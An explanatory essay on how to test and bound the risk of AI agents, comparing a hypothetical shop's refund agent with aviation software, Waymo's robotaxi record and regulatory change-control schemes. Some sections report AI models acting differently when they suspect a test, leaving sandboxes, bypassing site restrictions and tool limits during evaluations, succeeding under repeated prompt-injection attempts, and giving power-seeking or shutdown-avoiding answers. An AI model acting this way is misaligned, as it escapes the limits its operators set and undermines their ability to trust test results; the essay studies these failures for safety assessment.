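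The shop gets 1,000 conversations a day, so collecting 30,000 would take a month and collecting 3 million would take more than eight years. The shop could save time by running many copies of the agent on old messages, but someone still has to judge the results. At one minute per conversation, judging 30,000 would take staff 500 hours, and judging 3 million would take one full-time employee about 25 years.

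An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the agent has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure. Even at one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If the agent fails once, the testers need about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

How low the rate must be depends partly on the operating envelope. With refunds limited to $200 per conversation, a wrong payment in one conversation out of 10,000 would cost the shop $20 a day on average, and 30,000 clean tests would be more than enough to justify releasing the agent. If the agent could empty the shop's bank account, the same rate would mean a disaster about every ten days. So an enforced limit reduces the testing the shop needs, at least for harms that the limit covers, but it does little for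 the burn advice.

### Aircraft and ten billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone built agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. To see one failure, testers would expect to run a single copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

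Their calculation is less discouraging for systems that receive inputs slowly. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could support the same reliability claim in 16 days. The refund agent is closer to this slow system, because a conversation that takes a customer ten minutes takes the model much less time, and the shop can run many at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

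Littlewood and Strigini ask a slightly different question: after a clean period, how likely is the next period to be clean too? They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure, after a clean period t₀, is

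$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When t equals t₀, the odds are even, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for guards. After 30,000 clean conversations, the shop would have a 97% chance of a clean day tomorrow but only about an 8% chance of a clean year.

Testers normally fix the failures they find, but this helps less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

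### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

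A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and estimating its death rate takes longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to get within 20% of the true rate. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) questioned the assumption of only 100 cars and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. This is right, but driving a fleet of that size is no longer a test before release, because the public is sharing the road with it.

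Jones was replying to Strigini, who had defended the RAND calculation and pointed out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo's driverless cars have now driven nearly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same places.

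| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 |

These counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The gaps are far too large to be chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, provides outside support for an earlier period. It estimates that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

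The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Passing 275 million miles wouldn't change this by itself, since the RAND figure applies only if nobody dies in those miles.

The local records are also weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a car as safe as they are would have had a 15% chance of having none. The comparison also leaves out freeways, although Waymo's approved domain in California includes them, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

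Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. The results are therefore averaged over many versions of the driver, weighted towards recent ones. This is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety, but it can't show that the newest release is as good as the average. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

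The shop would struggle to compile a record like this for its agent. Waymo's sensors detect contact with other vehicles, federal rules require the company to report crashes, and the police keep records of crashes by human drivers. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may shop elsewhere without complaining, and few shops know how often their own staff make the same mistake.

### When the customers change

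Car engineers have proposed ways to reduce test driving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed these proposals in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and found that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They also note that the usual calculation assumes, among other things, that failures are independent of each other and that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the distance driven. Both of these assumptions can be wrong for an agent.

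Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent gives dangerous advice only to customers who mention an injury, and only 10% of the time. If one message in 10,000 mentions an injury, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A test of 30,000 conversations would include about three messages that mention an injury, so the agent would probably pass. Then the shop sells a batch of kettles with loose lids, and one message in 100 mentions a burn. The agent now gives dangerous advice about once a day instead of once every 100 days. The test was sound when the shop ran it, but the mix of customers has since changed.

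Testers can partly protect themselves against changes in the mix of messages by testing each type separately, as car engineers do with driving scenarios. They could collect 3,000 messages about injuries, far more than would turn up in a random sample, and measure the agent's failure rate on those alone. When the mix changes, they can recalculate the overall failure rate without new tests by multiplying each type's rate by its new frequency and adding the results. This works only if they thought to treat injuries as a separate type.

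A test result also applies to only one configuration of the agent, so the shop would have to revisit the result after changing the model or the tools.

### Attackers who try again

Attackers choose their messages and can keep trying until one works, unlike honest customers, whose messages vary by accident. The 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reports for planted instructions is for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could make 100 attempts and adapt them along the way succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time. Testing only single attempts would therefore understate that attacker's success rate by a factor of about 50 to 60.

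If the 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and others much less reliably, so repeating an attack it almost always resists gains the attacker little. The benchmark average hides the situations where the model is weaker, so it offers little reassurance to anyone deploying the agent in one of them.

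The rule of three also fails here for a more basic reason, which is that it assumes a fixed failure rate. Once an attacker finds wording that works, they can send it every day or publish it, and a one-in-a-million failure can quickly become common. The shop can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many conversations each account may start, but attackers can open more accounts.

### Long tasks

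A refund takes the agent a few steps, but writing software or investigating a market may take hundreds, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes k steps without an error with probability qᵏ. At 99% per step, it gets through four steps 96% of the time and through 100 steps only 37% of the time. To get through 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

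Real agents seem to do better than this formula predicts. If errors accumulated steadily with time, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. OpenAI's coding agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that took two to four hours, so they would be expected to finish only 21% of tasks twice as long, but they finished 35%. The agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes, though researchers may also hand over longer tasks only when they look manageable.

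Long tasks take a long time to test, even if agents succeed at them as often as at short ones. Checking 30,000 refund decisions at a minute each takes 500 hours. If each result is a report or a program that takes an hour to check, checking 30,000 of them takes 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Checking only the end result can also miss harm done along the way, as when an agent deletes a colleague's files and then finishes its program correctly.

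### Models that suspect a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave differently. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

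A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools. Another model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

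If the agent had treated 43% of its 30,000 failure-free conversations as tests, and testers gave those no weight, 17,100 would remain. The rule of three would then support a claim of at most about one failure in 5,700 conversations, instead of one in 10,000. That loss would be modest, but the larger problem is that the remaining conversations may not be typical. The most dangerous situations rarely happen naturally, so testers have to stage them, and staged situations are probably the easiest to recognise. The model might therefore behave better than usual in the tests that matter most.

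It could also go the other way, because a model that thinks a scenario isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios in one test, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often the model senses a test but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes what it does.

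The shop has an easier task than Anthropic because it can test the agent on real complaints from its own records. Nobody wrote those complaints as tests, so they contain few signs of a test.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed and ignores how close the others came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use these near misses. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one if sent 100 times. The researchers call the chance of a harmful reply to a given message its elicitation probability.

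They then look at how the worst message gets worse as the number of messages grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n reaches. In their data it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in messages therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose that the worst message in 100 makes the refund agent promise a free replacement in 0.1% of its replies, and the worst in 1,000 does so in 1%. In powers of ten these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again, the worst message in 10,000 has a probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 has 13%. Testers who had read one reply to each of 1,000 messages would probably have seen nothing wrong.

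Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data.

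In a second experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had made a bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what an agent does with real tools.

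These forecasts are much more informative than a clean test, but they don't give a guarantee as the rule of three does. They depend on the curve continuing beyond the data, which the experiments checked only up to about 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that later messages come from the same source as the test messages, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. If a shop's customers complain about different things after Christmas, the forecast has the same weakness as the test it starts from.

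### Releasing in stages

A company can release a system to a few people first and expand access as it collects more evidence. Waymo announced in July 2026 that driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would begin with its own employees. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from an interest list between February and August before opening the service to everyone.

The refund agent could start by drafting decisions on live messages while staff make the real ones. This tests the agent on the shop's current mix of customers at no risk to them. But the drafts fully test only the agent's first reply, because the customer's next message responds to what the staff member wrote. After this stage, the agent could handle 50 conversations a day itself, then 200, then all 1,000.

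Staged release limits how many people a failure affects before someone stops the agent, but it doesn't make a failure less likely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that the agent has handled 1,000 conversations without a failure should give it a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a million without one, however many stages the shop uses.

The benefit therefore depends on noticing failures quickly. Suppose staff read 50 randomly chosen conversations out of each day's 1,000, and one kind of serious failure happens once a day. On average, they will take 20 days to come across it. If the failure is a wrong refund, the $200 limit keeps the loss to $4,000. If it is harmful medical advice, about 20 people will have received it.

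Staff could find some problems sooner by watching for near misses. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live messages and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. Live data are also more representative than test data because they come from the agent's actual users. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar duty for car makers under ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Manufacturers must keep checking after release, including whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

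### Counting what the shop already knows

The bleak odds in Littlewood and Strigini's formula come from an observer who knows nothing beyond the clean run, and few buyers of an agent are that ignorant. Their full version has two more constants, a and b, for the observer's earlier beliefs:

$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

When a is 1, b works like additional clean conversations. If the shop considers earlier evidence, such as the developer's own tests, equivalent to 100,000 clean conversations, adding it to the shop's own 30,000 raises the chance of a clean year from 8% to 26%. To reach 90%, the earlier evidence would have to be equivalent to about 3.3 million clean conversations, more than 100 times what the shop collected. Almost all the confidence would then come from the prior belief rather than the shop's test.

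Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that such a belief needs a scientific basis. They consider whether a developer's good record could provide one. If a method has produced n systems and all n met the requirement, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier with five successful agents, that is six in seven. This estimate assumes that the new system is like the old ones, and they wrote that nobody had a convincing measure of how alike two pieces of software are.

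Other shops may have run millions of conversations through the same model, which is more shared experience than was available for most software in 1993. Their records would be good evidence of how the model handles a polite request for a late refund, but weaker evidence of how it handles a customer with burns, because a shoe shop won't have had many.

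## What happens when the envelope is widened or the model is replaced?

All the shop's evidence comes from running one model with three tools and a set of refund limits. Suppose the shop now wants the agent to change delivery addresses too, or the model's supplier releases a better one. The shop can make either change in a few minutes. Revalidation, gathering new evidence that a system is safe in new conditions or in a changed form, might take weeks, and the software runs just as well if the shop skips it. A robotaxi company can't expand into a new city as easily, at least in California.

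### How San Diego joined Waymo's map

*Safe, Routine, Ready*, a Waymo blog post, describes how the company prepares its cars for a new city. Waymo compares how they drive there with "a proven baseline" and looks for anything specific to that city. If it finds something, it refines the AI, validates the result on real roads and in simulation, and includes it in a regular software release.

Waymo builds a single driving system for all its cities, so a refinement made for San Diego should reach the cars in Phoenix too. Enlarging the domain also changes the system used in the old domain, and Waymo's safety review has to cover both changes.

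The California DMV approved the larger domain on 21 November 2025. Waymo's filing changes the map but keeps the descriptions of roads, speeds, weather and hours from the version the DMV approved that March. Those descriptions now apply to a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as the older Jaguar.

The state's utilities commission separately requires a company to submit an updated passenger safety plan if it intends to change its operations in a way that materially affects the plan. Waymo submitted one on 28 January 2026. Anyone could protest within 20 days, and the update takes effect only when the commission's staff approve it in writing. In the previous round, the commission's approval came about six weeks after the DMV's. The January plan also covers changes much smaller than adding a city, including a feature that lets riders honk the horn.

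Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That was more than nine months after the DMV's decision. Some of the time probably went on depots and chargers rather than safety, but Waymo had several points at which it could have found a problem and stopped.

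### Snow in Denver

When Waymo expanded to Denver, both the area and the weather its cars drove in changed. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the cars tested and collected 3D data there from September 2025, some with a person in the driver's seat and some empty. Employees then rode in them for more than a month. Public rides began on 1 September 2026, at first for selected users of the app, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). Chuang calls the edges of the service area "self-imposed".

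TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service. It adds that the company did not say whether its cars will drive in snow.

A year earlier, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had described how the company would add snow to the conditions its cars can drive in. Engineers first sort winter conditions into types, from a light dusting to a whiteout. They build software that can tell snow, slush and ice from bare road and slow the car when it loses grip. They test it on public roads, in simulation, and on closed courses where a car can slide on ice without hitting anyone. The company then decides which local conditions the cars may run in.

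By October 2025 the cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, which is useful for training but too few to show much about how often they crash. In the human record that Waymo uses for comparison, drivers have a crash with a reported injury about once every 265,000 miles, so an average human would have about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. People probably crash more often in snow, but most of the evidence that the cars are safe there still has to come from closed courses and simulations.

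The older evidence doesn't cover driving in snow, because snow changes how the car behaves. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs roughly 14 metres to brake to a stop on dry asphalt and about 98 on ice with a seventh of the grip. A driving system's record of avoiding thousands of pedestrians in Phoenix therefore doesn't show that it can avoid them in Denver in January.

In Europe, an authority certifies a vehicle design through type approval. TNW reports that under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the approved domain includes environmental limits, and a vehicle at the edge of that domain must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027, but no approval so far covers a Bavarian winter. California's system is somewhat similar, since the domain that the DMV approved excludes widespread snow.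 Waymo presumably can't remove that exclusion by itself.

### Adding a tool to the agent

The shop can let its agent change delivery addresses by adding one entry to the list of tools that gives the new tool's name, description and inputs. The model can call the tool in the next conversation.

The shop needs to recalculate the ceiling on harm straight away. If the average parcel is worth $80, an agent that wrongly redirected one in each of the day's 1,000 conversations would lose the shop $80,000, which is 16 times the daily cap on refunds. The payment software would not record any of this loss. The shop could lower the ceiling again by restricting the tool to addresses already saved to the account, or by limiting the number of changes per day.

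Tools can also be misused in combination. A fraudster could have the agent redirect a parcel, then claim it never arrived and collect a refund. Each action may be well within its own limit, so a reviewer who looked at the tools one at a time would probably approve both. Adding a fourth tool creates three new pairs to review, and adding a thirty-first creates thirty, not counting longer sequences.

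Still, someone competent could do this analysis in an afternoon, because it depends on what the software permits, not on how the model behaves. An agent's operator has an advantage here over a car maker, who can't learn how a car brakes on ice by reading its settings. It is reasonable to revise an exposure claim as quickly as the settings change, provided someone does the analysis.

It is much less reasonable for a competence claim. Staff graded the agent on old complaints, few of which asked for an address change, so nobody knows how often it will put the wrong flat number on a parcel, or how it will respond when two people who share an account ask for different things.

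Current products require fairly little of a customer who widens an agent's envelope. Companies often extend an agent with connectors, which link it to outside services such as email or a courier's tracking system. Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors that it continually reviews, and advises customers to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. It also warns that even an audited connector can deliver poisoned data, such as a document with hidden instructions. For add-ons that run on the user's own computer, it leaves the choice to the customer's administrators. The security advice is sensible, but a customer can add a connector without showing that the agent does its job well with it.

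The envelope may widen even when nobody at the shop has changed it. A company can read the code of a tool it installs locally and fix the version, but the owner of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the customer approves it. The courier might add a function for sending parcels back, and an agent with permission to use the whole connector would gain it immediately. The shop can prevent this by permitting only named functions, so that new ones stay blocked until someone permits them. This gives less protection if the courier changes what a function does but keeps its name.

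### The same envelope with a new model

When the shop replaces the model and changes nothing else, the refund cap still holds, because the argument for it never depended on the model. The evidence that the agent handles complaints well came from the old model, so the shop can't assume it applies to the new one.

A new model can complete more tasks under the same rules. In the Carnegie Mellon study of rules enforced by code, GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 70%, with the same airline rules and checks.

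That change was an improvement, and most upgrades probably are. An average improvement can still hide new mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff graded 1,800 of the old model's decisions and found 90 wrong, or 5%. The shop runs the new model on the same 1,800 complaints and the two disagree on 108. Staff need to read only those, and they find that:

- in 60, the new model is right and the old one was wrong;
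- in 40, the new model is wrong and the old one was right;
- in 8, both are wrong in different ways.

The new model therefore makes 90 − 60 + 40 = 70 mistakes, or 3.9%. The upgrade is worth having, but it would give the wrong answer to 40 customers whom the old agent treated correctly. If most of the 40 wrote in broken English, the shop should know that before it switches. This comparison takes staff a couple of hours, while grading all the decisions again would take about 30, so the shop has little reason to skip it.

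A sample of 1,800 complaints reveals little about rare failures, such as dangerous advice to someone with a burn, because it may not include one. The shop would have to gather that evidence again for each new model, and it may never have time to. If it changes models every four months and handles 1,000 conversations a day, no model handles more than about 120,000. Even if none of those goes seriously wrong, the rule of three supports only the claim that serious failures occur in no more than one in 40,000 conversations, which for this shop could mean one every 40 days. Combining the records of all its models would support a stronger claim only if the models fail in similar ways, which is hard to establish.

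Waymo faces a similar problem with its own software releases, but a shop that rents its model has less control over the timing. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the shop can delay the switch but not avoid it. It may also have tuned its instructions to the old model's behavior, and the new model may do worse until someone rewrites them.

### Who does the loosening

In California, Waymo can tighten its limits at any time, but it needs the state's approval to operate outside the domain it has on file. The person who decides whether to loosen an AI agent's limits is often waiting for the agent to finish its task.

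Each time a user of Claude Code approves a request, the envelope widens by one action, and users approve about 93% of the requests they see. Many stop looking at individual requests. According to Anthropic, experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt it more often while it works.

This could reflect growing carelessness or growing skill. A user who has watched an agent run a hundred harmless commands has some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and watching for surprising turns in the work is more useful than checking every routine step. But interrupting helps only when the user notices the mistake and can still stop it. There may be time to stop an agent that spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong file, but not one that sends a confidential document in a single step. Anthropic adds that drift gets harder to spot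 as models write more ambitious commands, and harder still when a user runs several agents at once.

A firm limit can make looser supervision safer. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project's folder and blocked the network by default, approval requests fell by 84%. Someone who used to see 100 requests would now see 16, and could give each one more thought. The sandbox restricted users somewhat at its boundary, but they could work inside it with far fewer interruptions.

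A company could copy the asymmetry in Waymo's permit by letting any employee remove a tool or lower a limit immediately, but requiring a second person to add a tool that someone wants. Some products partly support this. In Cowork, for example, a business customer's administrators can fix which folders the agent may open, and individual users can't extend the list.

### Turning the internet off

Organisations sometimes tighten limits too, usually after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that nobody had wanted from Claude:

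- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

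Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The cut applies to all of these evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press (*Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

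Here, the ease of changing settings helped safety. The company could stop the model from reaching real websites during tests without retraining it or even establishing why it had misbehaved. Tightening the envelope rarely requires new evidence about harm, because removing a route to the outside world can't give the agent a new way to damage it. But tightening can stop the agent from doing its job. If the shop removes the lookup tool in a hurry, the agent may have to guess when it refunds kettles.

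The shutdown also limits testing. People use Claude on the live web, where forms are real and sites change. An agent tested only offline first meets those conditions when customers get it, so releasing it widens the envelope beyond what the tests covered. Testers can narrow the gap with copies of real websites, but forms submitted on a copy don't reach a stranger.

### Is the car's domain turning into a permission?

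The contrast between cars and agents has become less sharp over the last few years. In its California filing, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments, and in its blog post on new cities it describes "a generalizable Driver" that needs fewer local adjustments with each city. The company announced five new cities in a single post, with driverless operations starting in Miami that day and in the other four within weeks. If the same driver is good nearly everywhere, a new city on the map looks less like a tested claim about the driver's ability there and more like permission to use a general ability, which is what an agent's envelope is.

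The formula for a car's risk combines the frequency, crash probability and severity of each scenario, and a new city mainly changes the frequencies. Suppose pedestrians there step out from behind parked vans at night three times as often as in the old city. In the earlier invented example, this scenario added 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk per kilometre. It would now add 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, even though the car handles each pedestrian as well as before. A company can estimate that increase by counting pedestrians, as long as the crash probability is the same in the new city. It can check this by comparing the car's driving with a baseline.

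Snow changes the probability of a crash, so the domain's weather limits still mark where the evidence ends. Waymo's geographic limits now seem close to permissions, while its weather limits still seem to be claims about what the cars can handle.

Even when only the map changes, though, Waymo validates its driver before each launch. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and companies differ. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and enlarged the area in July and again in August, with an employee in the car as a safety monitor. Passengers can't tell from such quick expansion whether the company gathered new evidence for the added streets or simply redrew the boundary.

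A general driver is also much narrower than a general-purpose model. It does one job, and a crash in Tampa counts the same as a crash in Phoenix, so a baseline from the old city makes sense in the new one. A new tool usually gives an agent a new job, which adds scenarios for which nobody has estimated any of the formula's three quantities.

For the shop, the nearest equivalent to a new city would be a second store that uses the same agent, tools and rules. The mix of products and complaints would differ, but staff could grade a sample of the agent's work there and compare the error rate for each type of complaint with the first store's. A company that widened its agents' work only in steps like this could keep its claim about their competence up to date, much as Waymo does.

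### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators of other products already oversee software that changes after approval, and some of their methods fall between requiring a full new review and letting the maker choose settings freely. In the United States, the maker of a medical device often has to go back to the FDA before selling a changed version. Since 2022, the law has also let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

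The maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from additional models of scanner, and commit to release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. After the FDA judges the test once, the maker runs it every year. A plan can't turn the program into a tool for diagnosing pneumonia, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use.

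Such a plan suits changes that the device maker can describe beforehand, such as retraining on data from new scanners. Replacing a general-purpose model with its successor is harder to describe, since the maker may not know what the supplier changed, and the new model may differ in ways that no one thought to test.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to someone else's system takes on the provider's duties.

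The AI Act treats ranking job applications as a high-risk use. If the provider of an agent that does this swaps the model without having planned for it, and the swap affects accuracy, the change would probably count as substantial. If the provider had planned the swap from the start and written down how it would test each new model, it would have a good argument that the change does not count. The Act thus rewards planning, as the FDA's scheme does. But an FDA reviewer checks the device maker's plan, whereas for most high-risk uses under the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and could be tempted to present a wide range of changes as planned.

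A refund agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither scheme binds the shop. It could still borrow the idea and write down what each kind of change requires before anyone is in a hurry to make one:

| Change | What the shop would do first |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Rerun the 1,800 graded complaints, read every disagreement, test messages about injuries separately, then start with 50 conversations a day |
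| Refund limit per conversation raised from $200 to $300 | Confirm that the $5,000 daily cap still holds, then grade a sample of complaints about dearer products |
| A second store | Grade a sample from that store and compare it with the first |
| A new tool or connector | Treat it as outside the plan: recalculate the worst day, check the tool in combination with the others, and collect test cases for the new job |
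| Any tighter limit | Apply it at once and check afterwards that the agent can still do its work |

The row for the model will come up most often, and it is the one the shop is most likely to fail to follow. A supplier may give the shop a few months' notice before it retires the old version. If the new model then fails on messages about injuries, the shop must fix the instructions in time, send all such messages to staff, or lower its written standard.

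## Do limits on each deployment bound a model's total risk?

Suppose the refund agent gives dangerous advice in only one conversation in a million. At 1,000 conversations a day, a shop can expect this about once every 2.7 years. If 1,000 shops run the same agent, the risk at each shop stays the same, but together they handle a million conversations a day, and on average one customer gets dangerous advice every day.

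Refund losses add up across shops in the same way, but each shop's payment software stops refunds at $5,000 a day. 1,000 shops can therefore lose at most $5 million a day through refunds. Limits on each deployment bound the total for any type of harm that every deployment caps. But the bound rises whenever the model's supplier signs up another shop, and the existing shops can't control that.

Checking a target for all the shops together would take years. To claim fewer than one case of dangerous advice a year among 1,000 shops, testers would have to show a rate below one in 365 million conversations. By the rule of three, that takes about 1.1 billion conversations without a failure, which is three years of conversations for those shops. With 10,000 shops, the target would be ten times stricter and the conversations would arrive ten times as fast, so the check would still take three years,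 and few shops would still be using the same model by then.

### One flaw in many shops

Suppose 1,000 shops each run an agent that loses its full $5,000 cap on one day in 1,000. If the shops' bad days are independent, about one shop has a bad day on any given date, and the total loss averages $5,000 a day. Now suppose the bad days come from a flaw in the model the shops share. Someone posts a sentence online that makes any of the agents approve a $200 refund. Twenty-five refunds use up one shop's cap, so 25,000 messages use up all of them, and the shops lose $5 million in a day. Either way, each shop has one bad day in 1,000, so it can't tell from its own records which kind of risk it faces.

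Engineers call the second kind a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that makes many deployments fail together because they share a component. It is a well-known problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in a million. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that stops both, such as a flood, they fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

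Besides using the same model, the shops may have copied the same instructions, bought the same harness and connected it to the same courier. If they all use the supplier's latest version automatically, one update can give every shop an agent that none of them has tested.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If half the shops switched to another supplier's model, the published sentence might work on only half of them. The benefit depends on how many weaknesses the two models share.

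*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, pairs of the 71 models tested agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. On another, pairs of the 349 models tested agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

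Random picking sets too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may choose the same one. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

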